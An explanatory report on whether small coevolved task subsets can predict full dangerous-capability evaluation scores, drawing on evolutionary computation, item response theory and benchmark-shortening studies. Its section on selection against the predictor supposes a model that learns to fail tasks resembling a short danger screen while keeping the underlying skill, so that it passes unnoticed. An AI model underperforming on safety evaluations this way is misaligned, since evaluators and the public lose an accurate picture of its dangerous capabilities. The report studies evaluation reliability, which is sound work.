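# Small coevolved task subsets as predictors of dangerous-capability evaluation results, and their failure under selection

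## Full test suites, small subsets and the question of skipping tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help cause serious harm. Most of these tests concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI research done by the model itself, which could speed up the development of even more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results. A full set of tests takes money, time and scarce experts, so evaluators have good reason to want a few tasks whose result predicts that of the whole set. Researchers in evolutionary computation, a field of computer science that imitates natural selection to solve problems, have a method for finding such small sets, known as coevolved fitness predictors.

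### What the tests consist of

An ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a dangerous-capability evaluation must also measure how the model's performance changes a credible path to harm.

Evaluators combine several methods, which Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts into automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Automated tests include question sets, such as 322 questions on virology laboratory know-how written by PhD-level virologists. They also include agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. In CyberGym, a suite of cyber tasks, the agent receives the source code of a vulnerable program and a description of the bug. It must produce an input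 that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. In red-teaming, specialists play the adversary and probe the model by hand. An uplift trial compares people who have access to the model with people who do not.

Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red-teaming, two uplift trials in biology, automated biology tests and a separate group of autonomy evaluations. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's verdict on chemical and biological risk for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and concluded that most of it rested on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. This limits any shortcut, because a few tasks can stand in for a suite of scored tasks, but it is much less clear that they can stand in for an expert's judgement.

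Results matter because of capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for instance, concerns whether a model could let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. That wording doesn't include a test score, so evaluators have to work out what score, on which tasks, would count as reaching the threshold.

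### What a full suite costs

The cost of the automated tests depends heavily on how long each attempt may run. Models process text in tokens, fragments roughly the length of a short word, and users pay by the token. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its cyber tasks. It paid around $10 per attempt on average, and under $60 for the most expensive. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 80 tasks would cost about $8,000 per model, which is very little for a frontier developer. *SecProbe* (2026), a system for testing coding agents on software vulnerabilities, reports a budget of about $5,000 for nine models to attempt each of 353 tasks once under each of two harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), or roughly 80 cents an attempt.

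Attempts with small token budgets miss some of what models can do, however. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model with a budget under 30 million completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Longer tasks need more tokens. An agent needs thousands for work that a person finishes in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Testing therefore becomes more expensive as models improve and evaluators move on to longer tasks. Tests of AI research ability are already expensive. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, it let them spend up to $10,000 per run, The Decoder reported.

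Human studies take longer than any of this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to see whether access to language models helped them with the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with the models completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which was not a significant difference. The last session took place in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, so a study like this can't be repeated for every model release.

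Outside testers are also short of time with the models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that testers usually get days rather than weeks, and that two had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may force it to skip some releases. New tasks are expensive too. A company that wanted to build a harder cyber test from unpublished software flaws told Axios that a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Limited staff and calendar time are therefore stronger reasons for a short test than the price of tokens.

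Some researchers already run only a small subset of a test suite. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used ten of CyberGym's more than a thousand tasks, a subset that CyberGym's creators recommend as representative. Those ten took about 100 hours of computing, and the whole suite would have taken about a hundred times as much.

### Full scores and subset scores

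Suppose an evaluator has run several models on the full suite, the complete set of tasks she wants results for. She can put the outcomes in a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. A model's full score is the share of all the tasks that it solves. The models whose full scores she already knows are her reference models. She then picks a few of the columns, and a model's subset score is the share of those tasks that it solves. In the invented matrix below, she has picked tasks 2, 4 and 5.

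| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 (subset) | Task 3 | Task 4 (subset) | Task 5 (subset) | Task 6 | Full score | Subset score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| B (reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| C (reference) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| D (new) | ? | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 | ? | unknown | 3 of 3 |

The subset predicts the full scores of the three reference models perfectly, since each model solved the same fraction of the subset as of the full suite. Model D has attempted only the three chosen tasks and solved them all, so its predicted full score is 6 of 6, but its true score could be anything from 3 to 6. If the developer's threshold is 5 of 6, D could fall on either side of it. No reference model solved more than four tasks, so the matrix provides no evidence about models as strong as D may be.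 Predicting the full score of a model that is stronger than the reference models, or unlike them, is extrapolation.

Real matrices are bigger than this one, but often still smaller than one would like. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) gathered eight matrices for ordinary agent benchmarks, each covering 13 to 101 agents and 45 to 307 tasks.

### Estimating, ranking and deciding

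A subset score can be used to estimate a model's full score, to rank several models, or to decide whether one model is above a threshold. People confuse these aims, but a subset can do well at one and badly at another. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening language-model benchmarks, therefore treats score, ranking and decision separately, and credits a method only with the kind of result that was checked in the original paper.

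Suppose two invented models, X and Y, are tested on a suite of 500 tasks and a subset of 50, and a score of 50% or more crosses the danger threshold. In the first case, X and Y score 44% and 54% on the full suite, and 36% and 46% on the subset. The subset gives the right ranking and the right gap between the models, but both estimates are 8 points too low, which wrongly puts Y below the threshold. In the second case, the full scores are 20% and 80%, and the subset scores are 34% and 66%. Both estimates are off by 14 points, but the ranking and both threshold decisions are right because neither model is near the threshold. In the third case, the full scores are 49% and 51%, and the subset scores are 50% and 48%. Neither estimate is off by more than 3 points, but the ranking is reversed, X causes a false alarm, and Y is wrongly judged safe.

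A screen is a short test used to decide which models receive the full suite. A model like Y, which passes the screen although the full suite would place it above the threshold, is a missed model. For a safety evaluator, missing a model is a more serious mistake than a false alarm, which wastes one run of the full suite, because the missed model may be released without the safeguards that the policy requires.

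The same split appears in real data. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a 40-task subset that ranks 25 systems in nearly the same order as the full set. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.94, which means that about 97% of pairs come out in the right order. The subset's scores are off by 2.5 points on average and by 11.1 at worst. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but an 11-point error near a threshold could lead to the wrong decision. Ndzomga found a wider gap across the eight agent benchmarks. Under several kinds of change in the agents, the best rank correlations stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, while R², a measure of how well the subset predicts the actual scores (1 is perfect), fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54.

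Reaching a verdict can take far more tasks than a good-looking partial score suggests. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished benchmark runs to see what share of the tasks would have been enough to reach the same verdict on which of two systems was better. The decision rule could leave up to a quarter of comparisons open and had to keep wrong verdicts to 5%. One benchmark needed 15% of its tasks, another 25% and a third 90%. A fourth still failed at 95% because too many comparisons stayed open. Huang compared pairs of systems and did not test danger thresholds, but both involve yes-or-no verdicts that become hard when the scores are close to the dividing line.

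### Evolving a subset

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones, and scores each with a fitness function. It keeps the better candidates, makes new ones by combining parts of two old ones (crossover) and by small random changes (mutation), and repeats this for many generations. A candidate can be anything described by a list of choices, including a selection of test tasks. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025), each candidate is a selection of a fixed number of benchmark items, and its fitness measures how closely scores on those items predict the full scores of a group of models. Coevolution adds a second population, and the fitness of each population depends on the other. *Towards co-evolution of fitness predictors and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a version in which one population holds solutions to a problem and the other holds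 fitness predictors, which can be small subsets of the data that stand in for full evaluation. Researchers in this field call the full score objective fitness and the score on the chosen tests subjective fitness.

Such a search mostly needs the candidates' ranking to decide which to keep, and their exact scores matter little. *LEVI* (2026), a recent system for evolutionary search with language models, therefore picks its small test set by how well the set preserves the candidates' order. A safety evaluator applying a threshold also needs accurate scores.

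### Selection against the predictor

Every subset score contains some error, and choosing models by that score can also select for the error. Suppose three versions of a model each have a true full score of 54%, but their subset scores are 46%, 54% and 62%. The errors are due to chance and average zero. An evolutionary search treats a high score as the mark of a good solution, so it keeps the version at 62% and overrates it by 8 percentage points. In safety testing, a high score indicates danger, so a developer who wants to release without extra safeguards would prefer the version at 46%. If the threshold is 50%, that version is a missed model, because its true score is above the threshold but its subset score is below it.

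Selection against the predictor means choosing or training models because they score favourably on the subset, which in safety testing means a low danger score. A team can do this without bad faith by saving many versions during training, running the short test on each and continuing with the ones that pass. Training is potentially worse than choosing because it can create new prediction errors, while choosing only picks among existing ones. For example, a model might learn to fail at tasks that resemble the subset while keeping the underlying skill on other tasks.

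A prediction can also be wrong because the model is new. *PACE* (2026) proposes cheap tests as a gate before full agent evaluations, at about a hundredth of the cost. Its main stated limitation is that the reference models must be representative of future models. Model D in the table illustrates this problem. A new model's error may go in either direction, and nobody picked the model for its error. Selection favours errors in the convenient direction, and can do so even among models that closely resemble the reference models.

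*DecoEvo* (2026) reports a case in which high scores were favoured. One method it compared improved a system's answers to HealthBench, a set of health questions, using marking criteria that developed along with the system. By the end of the run, the score under those criteria was still high, at 89.1, but the score under the official criteria had peaked and then declined.

It is therefore unknown whether a small coevolved subset could predict a frontier model's full score well enough to decide whether the model needs the full suite. It is also unknown how much of that accuracy would remain once developers chose or trained their models using the subset score. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that coevolves a subset of a dangerous-capability suite, checks it on models that played no part in building it, and then selects models by their scores on it. Ling and colleagues' catalogue,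 which runs to August 2026, includes a few methods for safety tests, one of them for prompts that get round a model's safeguards, but it labels none as coevolved or as made for a dangerous-capability suite. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* evolves its subsets against a fixed record of past results, with no second population, and the ten recommended CyberGym tasks did not come from any such search.

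## How coevolved fitness predictors work

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson developed coevolved fitness predictors between 2005 and 2008 to speed up symbolic regression, in which a computer looks for a formula that fits a set of data points. An evolutionary search for such a formula spends most of its time checking each candidate at every data point. The evolution of image filters, small programs that remove noise from a picture, has the same problem. *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (Drahošová, 2017) reports that one search for a filter typically evaluates 200,000 candidates on tens of thousands of pixels each.

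Schmidt and Lipson instead tested the candidate formulas on a handful of data points and used a second evolutionary search to choose those points. A formula corresponds to an AI model, a data point to a task, and the handful of points to the task subset.

### The search step by step

The algorithm maintains populations of solutions, predictors and trainers. The solutions are candidate formulas, and the predictors are small sets of data points. The trainers are a few solutions that the computer has scored on every data point. They serve the same purpose as reference models. All three populations can be small. *Coevolution of Fitness Predictors* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2008) used one population of 128 members and two of 8 and 10.

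Šikulová and Sekanina (2012), in *Coevolution in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, adapted the method to a form of evolutionary search that represents each program as a grid of simple operations wired together. Their version runs as follows:

1. The computer creates random solutions, predictors and trainers, and runs every trainer on all the data points.
2. It uses each predictor to estimate the trainers' scores, compares the estimates with their full scores, and picks the predictor with the smallest average error.
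3. It scores all the solutions with that predictor alone, keeps the best solution and makes varied copies of it.
4. Every so often it copies the leading solution into the set of trainers, runs it on all the data points and discards the oldest trainer.
5. It breeds new predictors by crossover and mutation, tests them on the updated trainers, and goes on scoring solutions with the best of them.
6. When a solution's subset score is high enough to count as success, the computer checks it on all the data points. If the full score is high enough too, the search ends. If not, the predictors have to improve.

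Only trainers and solutions that look finished therefore receive a full evaluation. Šikulová and Sekanina used 8 trainers and 32 predictors, each predictor consisting of 12 of the 200 data points. They took some trainers from the leading solutions and generated the rest at random to keep the set varied. The predictors evolved by one generation for every hundred generations of solutions. Drahošová, who published her earlier papers under the name Šikulová, found that frequent exchanges between the populations spoiled the search because the scoring changed before the solutions could adapt to it.

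### The error formula and a small example

Drahosova, Sekanina and Wiglasz, in *Adaptive Fitness Predictors in Coevolutionary Cartesian Genetic Programming*, give the formulas. Let T be the full suite of k tasks and P a subset of m of them. Let g(s, j) be 1 if model s solves task j and 0 if it doesn't. The full score f and the subset score f̂ are then

f(s, T) = (1/k) Σ g(s, j), summed over all k tasks in T

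f̂(s, P) = (1/m) Σ g(s, j), summed over the m tasks in P

and the error of the subset, measured on u trainers s₁ to sᵤ, is

error(P) = (1/u) Σ |f(sᵢ, T) − f̂(sᵢ, P)|, summed over the u trainers.

The search is for the subset with the smallest error. The vertical bars prevent an estimate that is too high for one trainer from cancelling out one that is too low for another.

In an invented example, four models have attempted all six tasks in a suite. A fifth model, E, is added later and is not used to choose the subset.

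| Model | Tasks solved | Full score | Score on {1, 2} | Score on {2, 5} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (trainer) | 1, 2, 3 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B (trainer) | 1, 2 | 0.333 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C (trainer) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.833 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D (trainer) | 1 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| E (new) | 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The subset {1, 2} is off by 0.500 for A, 0.667 for B, 0.167 for C and 0.333 for D, an average of 0.417. Both tasks are so easy that A, B and C get perfect scores on them. The subset {2, 5} combines an easy task with a hard one. It is exactly right for A and off by 0.167 for each of the others, an average of 0.125, so it is the better predictor.

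With only 15 possible pairs, anyone can try them all. But there are more than a billion billion ways to choose 12 data points out of 200, so the method needs a search. Crossover might take the first task of {2, 5} and the second of {1, 4} to make {2, 4}, and mutation might replace one task with another at random.

Model E shows how the winning subset can fail. It solves four of the six tasks, and three of the four trainers solve fewer, but it scores 0 on {2, 5}. The trainers all solve the tasks in order of difficulty, so any trainer that solves task 5 also solves task 2. E breaks that pattern by failing an easy task and solving one that no trainer could.

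The subset {2, 4} also has an error of 0.125, because C is the only trainer that solves either task 4 or task 5. But E scores 0.5 on {2, 4}, which is much closer to its true score. Further searching would not have separated the two subsets, because that requires information about models unlike the trainers.

If E became a fifth trainer, the error of {2, 5} would rise to 0.233 and that of {2, 4} only to 0.133, so the search would switch to {2, 4}. Adding trainers is supposed to correct the predictor in this way. But in Šikulová and Sekanina's version, a solution becomes a trainer when it has the best subset score, and E has the worst possible. The random trainers help little, because the computer generates them from scratch instead of drawing them from the current solutions. An overrated solution soon rises to the top and gets a full evaluation, which exposes the predictor's mistake, but an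 underrated one disappears before anybody learns its full score.

A symbolic regression search that underrates a good formula may well find another, but in a danger test the underrated model is the one an evaluator most needs to catch. Safety testers who borrowed the method would therefore have to choose models for full evaluation differently, for instance by picking those for which equally good subsets give different predictions, as {2, 4} and {2, 5} do for E. *Trainer selection strategies for coevolving rank predictors*, a 2011 evolutionary computation paper that compares four ways of choosing the candidates for full evaluation, called trainers, notes that earlier work had mostly tried to improve the predictors and had often treated the choice of trainers as an afterthought.

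### Why a predictor need only fit the current solutions

Researchers used approximate scores long before Schmidt and Lipson, usually from a fitness model, such as a neural network that estimates a solution's score or a coarse simulation that replaces a computationally demanding one. Schmidt and Lipson set out to solve three problems with these models, which Drahošová explains in more detail. First, training a fitness model takes a lot of computing, which can cancel out the computing it saves. Second, nobody knows in advance how detailed the model should be, since a finer approximation is more accurate but takes more computing. Third, any approximation loses some accuracy, which in the worst case leads the search away from the best solution.

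Coevolution reduces the computation needed for training because a predictor is a short list of data points, and the computer has to run only a few trainers in full. It addresses the loss of accuracy by replacing predictors as the solutions change. It was less successful at settling the level of detail, at least at first, because somebody still had to decide how many data points a predictor should contain. Šikulová and Sekanina carried out more than 100,000 runs to find good settings for their experiment, and the best subset size differed between problems. Later versions adjust the size during the search.

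A predictor can be this small because selection only compares the solutions that currently exist. Early in a search most formulas are bad, and a few well-spread points are enough to tell the bad ones from the worst. Later the surviving formulas agree almost everywhere, and the useful points are the few where they still differ, perhaps at a sharp peak in the curve. A subset that suits the first generation would be nearly useless for the thousandth, and vice versa. Drahosova and colleagues say that a predictor can't approximate the scores of all possible solutions, but its focus shifts as the search goes on.

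Schmidt and Lipson went further and allowed predictors that don't represent the full score, provided that they steer the search well. In their early work, they trained predictors to tell good solutions from bad ones, which is closer to ranking solutions than to estimating their scores. *Co-evolving Fitness Predictors for Accelerating and Reducing Evaluations* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2007) also applies the idea to pen-stroke drawings, where the only full evaluation was a person's opinion. The predictors learned what the user liked from fewer than ten prompts. For tests that need scarce experts, this is a more encouraging precedent than the regression results, although the drawing task had no threshold that a prediction could put a drawing on the wrong side of.

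This freedom is harder to use in safety testing, where applying a threshold requires accurate scores. An evolutionary search also produces thousands of closely related solutions, and each generation consists of slightly altered copies of the one before. Frontier models, by contrast, arrive a few at a time, often from different developers, and each may differ a lot from the last.

Even during the search, a higher subset score doesn't always mean a higher full score. Drahosova and colleagues measure the speed of a search by the change in the best solution's full score, which can be negative because the subset score guides the search. In a typical run plotted by Šikulová and Sekanina, the best score rose steadily in the standard search, but in the coevolved search it jumped up and down as each new predictor took over, ending with a large rise. These reversals were acceptable because a full check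 at the end decided whether the search had succeeded.

### Tests that evolve to be hard

Coevolving tests with solutions is older than fitness prediction. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) rewarded tests for being difficult in order to find better solutions, not to estimate their scores.

Hillis wanted sorting networks that could sort any input with few comparisons. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two numbers if they are in the wrong order. For 16 numbers, the best network anyone had designed used 60 comparisons. When Hillis evolved networks and tested them on random inputs, the best one used 65. He noticed that after a few generations nearly all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones. He also noticed that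 the population tended to get stuck on solutions that were good but not the best.

Hillis then added a population of "parasites", each a group of 10 to 20 test cases. Each parasite was paired with the network at the same place on a grid and scored by how many of its tests that network failed. Once many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exploited it multiplied, and those networks became less common. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons. Hillis reports that the runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives figures only for the best network from each kind of run.

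The six-task example shows why hard tests give poor estimates. A Hillis-style search would reward the tasks that the four trainers fail most often, and so might settle on {4, 6}. A, B and D then score 0 and C scores 0.5. All four scores are too low, and the average error is 0.333, compared with 0.125 for {2, 5}. An evaluator could correct for the average shortfall, but no correction could separate A, B and D, which all score 0 on the subset and have full scores from 0.167 to 0.500. Uncorrected, the scores would also err in the wrong direction for a danger test, because they make all four models look less capable than they are.

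Tests that are too hard can even stop a search. Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, studied disengagement, in which every candidate fails every test (or passes every test), so all scores are equal and selection can't favor any candidate. They set up a simple contest between two populations and gave the parasites a built-in advantage. When they rewarded parasites for every win, the populations disengaged for hundreds of generations and got worse. When they gave the highest reward to parasites that lost about a quarter of the time, the populations stayed engaged, even when the parasites' advantage was larger. Moderately hard tests thus help a search more than the hardest ones do, though they still don't have to be representative.

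Drahošová's thesis directly compares the two kinds of subset, using a study of image filters she did with Sekanina. Noise had corrupted about 5% of the pixels in the training picture. One search looked for sets of pixels that predicted the filters' full scores, and the other looked for pixels that the filters handled badly. In the first search, corrupted pixels made up 4.96% to 5.09% of the best subsets, nearly the same share as in the whole picture. In the second, their share was 5.33% to 6.11%, and it was highest in the smallest subset.

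The filters came out about equally good, so the choice between accurate and hard tests hardly matters if the aim is a good filter. But it matters to an evaluator who wants the score itself, because a search that rewards hard tests pushes the subset away from the full suite's mix of tasks. The shift was modest here, perhaps because a noisy picture contains only a few kinds of pixel. It could be larger in a suite whose tasks vary more in difficulty.

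### How much time the method saves

In the 2008 regression experiments, coevolved predictors reduced the computation needed for evaluation, found solutions more reliably and produced less bloat, meaning formulas that grow longer without getting better. They also performed well as randomly generated test problems became more complex. Schmidt and Lipson's earlier paper, *Co-evolution of Fitness Maximizers and Fitness Predictors*, similarly found that the advantage grew with the complexity of the formulas. Eureqa, a program that finds equations in data, later used the method.

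Šikulová and Sekanina ran a standard search and a coevolved one 50 times each on five test functions. A formula counted as a success if it came close enough to the right value at 97% of the 200 data points. The last two columns below compare the two searches' medians.

| Function | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, coevolved | Reduction in data-point checks | Speed-up in running time |
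|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 100% | 100% | 5 times | 2.03 times |
| F2 | 100% | 100% | 22 times | 2.61 times |
| F3 | 78% | 100% | 19 times | 5.45 times |
| F4 | 80% | 100% | 9 times | 2.57 times |
| F5 | 24% | 100% | 12 times | 5.12 times |

The time savings are smaller than the savings in checks because running a second population also takes time. The time savings also exclude the 100,000 tuning runs. The higher success rates are harder to explain by reduced computation alone. Drahošová suggests that changing the predictors helps a search escape from solutions that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. Hillis saw the same effect with his parasites. In a later comparison in her thesis, the coevolved search still solved F5 in 92% of runs, compared with 27% for the standard search.

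Only F2 allows a direct comparison with Schmidt and Lipson's 2008 work. Their program needed about 7 million data-point checks to solve it, while Šikulová and Sekanina's needed about 500,000. The two programs represent formulas differently, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the predictors.

The method worked on image filters too. A subset of 15% of the pixels gave filters as good as those from the whole picture and took about a third of the time. For a picture with half its pixels corrupted, 1% was enough, and the search ran 10.7 times faster.

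All of these problems tolerate small mistakes. A formula may miss 3% of the data points, and a filter may leave a few specks. But a digital circuit is broken if it gives the wrong output for a single combination of inputs. Šikulová and Sekanina cite earlier work in which testing on only some of the input combinations failed to produce correct circuits. A dangerous-capability suite may resemble the circuits if one rare success is enough to cause concern, but it resembles the formulas if what matters is the share of tasks solved.

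The speed-ups also depend on having very many candidates. Eight trainers add almost no computation to a search over a million formulas, but reference models add a lot of work if an evaluator has few other models to test. Suppose a suite has 500 tasks, the subset has 50, and the evaluator needs 20 reference models. Running the reference models in full takes 10,000 attempts, and testing ten new models on the subset brings the total to 10,500. Running those ten models on the full suite would have taken only 5,000. If every task takes the same amount of computation, the subset starts to save computation overall with the 23rd new model. If the full results for the reference models already exist, it does so with the first.

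Later researchers have looked for other ways to avoid evaluations. *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024) cites methods that estimate a solution's score from its ancestors, and others that fill in missing entries in a table of solutions and tests.

### Training subsets for a neural network

In *Towards co-evolution of fitness predictors and Deep Neural Networks*, Funika and Koperek apply the idea to evolving neural network designs. Judging a design means training a network from scratch, so they proposed training each candidate on a small part of the data. To test this, they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. A network trained on all of them recognised 99.21% of the test images.

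They then ran an evolutionary search over subsets of a fixed size, with 128 subsets in the population and 100 rounds of selection. To score a subset, they trained a new copy of the same network on it and measured the network's accuracy on the full test set. With 500 training images, accuracy ranged from 44.89% for the worst subset to 94.24% for the best. The range narrowed as the subsets grew, to 84.86–96.44% with 1,000 images and 95.94–98.28% with 4,000. One pass through 500 images took about half a second, compared with 58 seconds for the whole collection.

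A spread of 49 points between subsets of the same size suggests that the choice of examples can matter a great deal when there are few of them. The low end of the range may be partly due to chance, however. The worst subset of 250 images reached 50.77%, better than the worst subset of 500, which is odd if the figures reflect only the quality of the images. Each subset's network was also trained from scratch, so an unlucky training run could make a decent subset look bad. The high end is probably slightly inflated, because the search selected subsets by their accuracy on the same test images used for the reported figures.

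Funika and Koperek looked for images that trained one network well. They did not compare predicted with full scores across several networks, which is what the error formula measures. A subset could train a network well and still rank two designs in the wrong order, for example if one design learns more from a few images but the other does better on all 60,000. They argued that comparing designs on a subset would be fair because every design would face the same one, but they did not test this, and left the coevolution of subsets and network designs to future work.

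## How well small subsets predict the full scores of language models

Language-model researchers have checked short tests much more thoroughly than Funika and Koperek checked theirs, because public leaderboards record how hundreds of models did on every question. Researchers usually build a subset from some models' results, then compare predicted and full scores for other models. If the new models resemble those used to build the subset, 50 to 100 well-chosen questions often predict the full score to within two or three percentage points. The error can be several times larger when the new models are stronger, and most of the sophisticated selection methods then do worse than choosing questions at random.

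### Why a few tasks can replace many

A small subset can predict a model's full score because the tasks in a suite overlap in the abilities they test. If every model solves the tasks in order of difficulty, as the four trainers in the six-task example did, then how far a model gets along that order determines its whole row in the response matrix. A few tasks spread along the order are enough to estimate that point. Such a matrix has one dimension. Real matrices have more, since a model may be good at finding software bugs but bad at exploiting them. But if 200 tasks draw on only three or four separate abilities, most of a model's results can be roughly predicted from a few of the others.

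The survey by Ling and colleagues lists the signs of this overlap: models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, many tasks barely distinguish one model from another, and the matrix has few effective dimensions. It cites studies of GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (exam questions) and LongBench (questions about long documents) in which fewer than 20% of the questions gave nearly the same results as the full set.

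Some of the overlap is visible in the wording. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* found two GSM8K problems about the same three lockers. One gives the size of the smallest and asks for the largest, and the other does the reverse. Other overlap shows up only in the results. Models scored similarly on a problem about gold and silver coins and one about marking a history test, though the two look unrelated.

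Overlap depends on the models as well as the tasks. If every past model solved both of two tasks or failed both, one task looks redundant, but the next model may solve only one, as Model E did in the six-task example.

### The error of a random subset

Any method for choosing tasks has to beat a random draw. If a model's full score is p, the suite has N tasks and the evaluator draws n of them at random, the standard error of the subset score is

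√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

The second fraction shrinks the standard error as the subset grows, and brings it to zero when n equals N. For 20 tasks out of 200 and a full score of 30%, the standard error is about 9.7 percentage points. About one random subset in three gives an estimate that differs from the full score by more than that, and about one in twenty differs by more than 19 points. The standard error falls to 5.6 points with 50 tasks and 3.2 with 100.

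For a fixed number of sampled tasks, the size of the full suite hardly affects the error. Sampling 20 tasks from 10,000 would give an error of 10.2 points, only slightly more than sampling 20 from 200. Claims that 1% of a benchmark is enough therefore need to be converted into numbers of tasks, because 1% is 100 questions in a 10,000-question benchmark but two tasks in a 200-task suite.

An evaluator who gives the same subset to every model faces a further problem, which Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, worked out. If the draw happens to contain too many easy tasks, all the models look better than they are. Averaged over M models with similar standard errors, this common shift has a standard deviation of

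standard error × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M )

where ρ is the average correlation between the results of two models. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the evaluator has many models. The 9.7 points then become a common shift of 6.9 points, and about 15% of random draws move the average score by more than 10 points. Testing more models doesn't help, because the fault lies in the tasks. Ling, Zhong and colleagues think that the correlation comes from the way developers build models, with similar designs, overlapping training data and, in some cases, one model learning from the output of another.

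A shift shared by all models can put every one of them on the wrong side of a threshold, but it's the easiest error to correct. An evaluator who knows the full scores of some reference models can see that the subset raises scores by, say, 7 points, and subtract that amount. Much of the success of the methods below comes from this adjustment.

### Clustering, item response theory and regression

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) divides efficient benchmarking into two stages, choosing the tasks and predicting the full score from the results on those tasks.

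Anchor Points, which Vivek and colleagues introduced in 2024, clusters tasks that similar sets of past models solved. The subset consists of the most central task from each cluster, weighted in proportion to the cluster's size.

Two other early methods, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, use item response theory, a set of statistical models from human testing. The theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each task two numbers, a difficulty β and a discrimination α, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The chance that a model solves a task is

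1 / (1 + e^(−(αθ − β)))

A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of solving an easy task with α = 2 and β = 0, and a 12% chance of solving a hard one with α = 2 and β = 4. With an ability of 2, the chances are 98% and 50%.

To predict a score, the evaluator first estimates α and β for every task from the results of the reference models. She then gives the new model a few tasks and finds the ability that makes its results most likely. If the model solves the easy task above and fails the hard one, that ability is 1. The formula then gives the model's chance of solving each task it hasn't attempted. For a task with α = 2 and β = 2, the chance is 50%. The predicted full score is the number of tasks the model has solved plus the sum of these chances.

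The better of tinyBenchmarks' two versions, gp-IRT, averages this prediction with a cluster-weighted score like that of Anchor Points. Metabench divides the range of abilities into bands and picks the most informative question for each, usually one that a model of that ability has an even chance of solving. Metabench drew on results from more than 5,000 models, and *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* reports Metabench's average error as 1.5%.

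*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It reports that 1–3% of the questions, or roughly 50 to 150, were enough to predict a model's performance. This is the closest result to the subject of this report, but questions answered in one step are much simpler than cyber tasks with many steps.

Bowyer and colleagues treat the problem as regression, predicting a model's full score from its results on a few tasks. They choose those tasks with a procedure called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). It starts with the task whose outcome carries the most information about the full score, then repeatedly adds the task with the highest ratio of information about the full score to overlap with the tasks already chosen. This favours tasks of medium difficulty.

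To predict the full score, they fit a weight for each chosen task and each pair of tasks, because solving both tasks in a pair may be more informative than the two successes counted separately. They use a form of regression that penalises large weights, since there are often fewer reference models than tasks and ordinary regression would then fit noise.

They tested this method on seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using 30 reference models and 10% of the questions. Its root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 for gp-IRT, 3.5 for the plain average of a random subset and 4.9 for Anchor Points.

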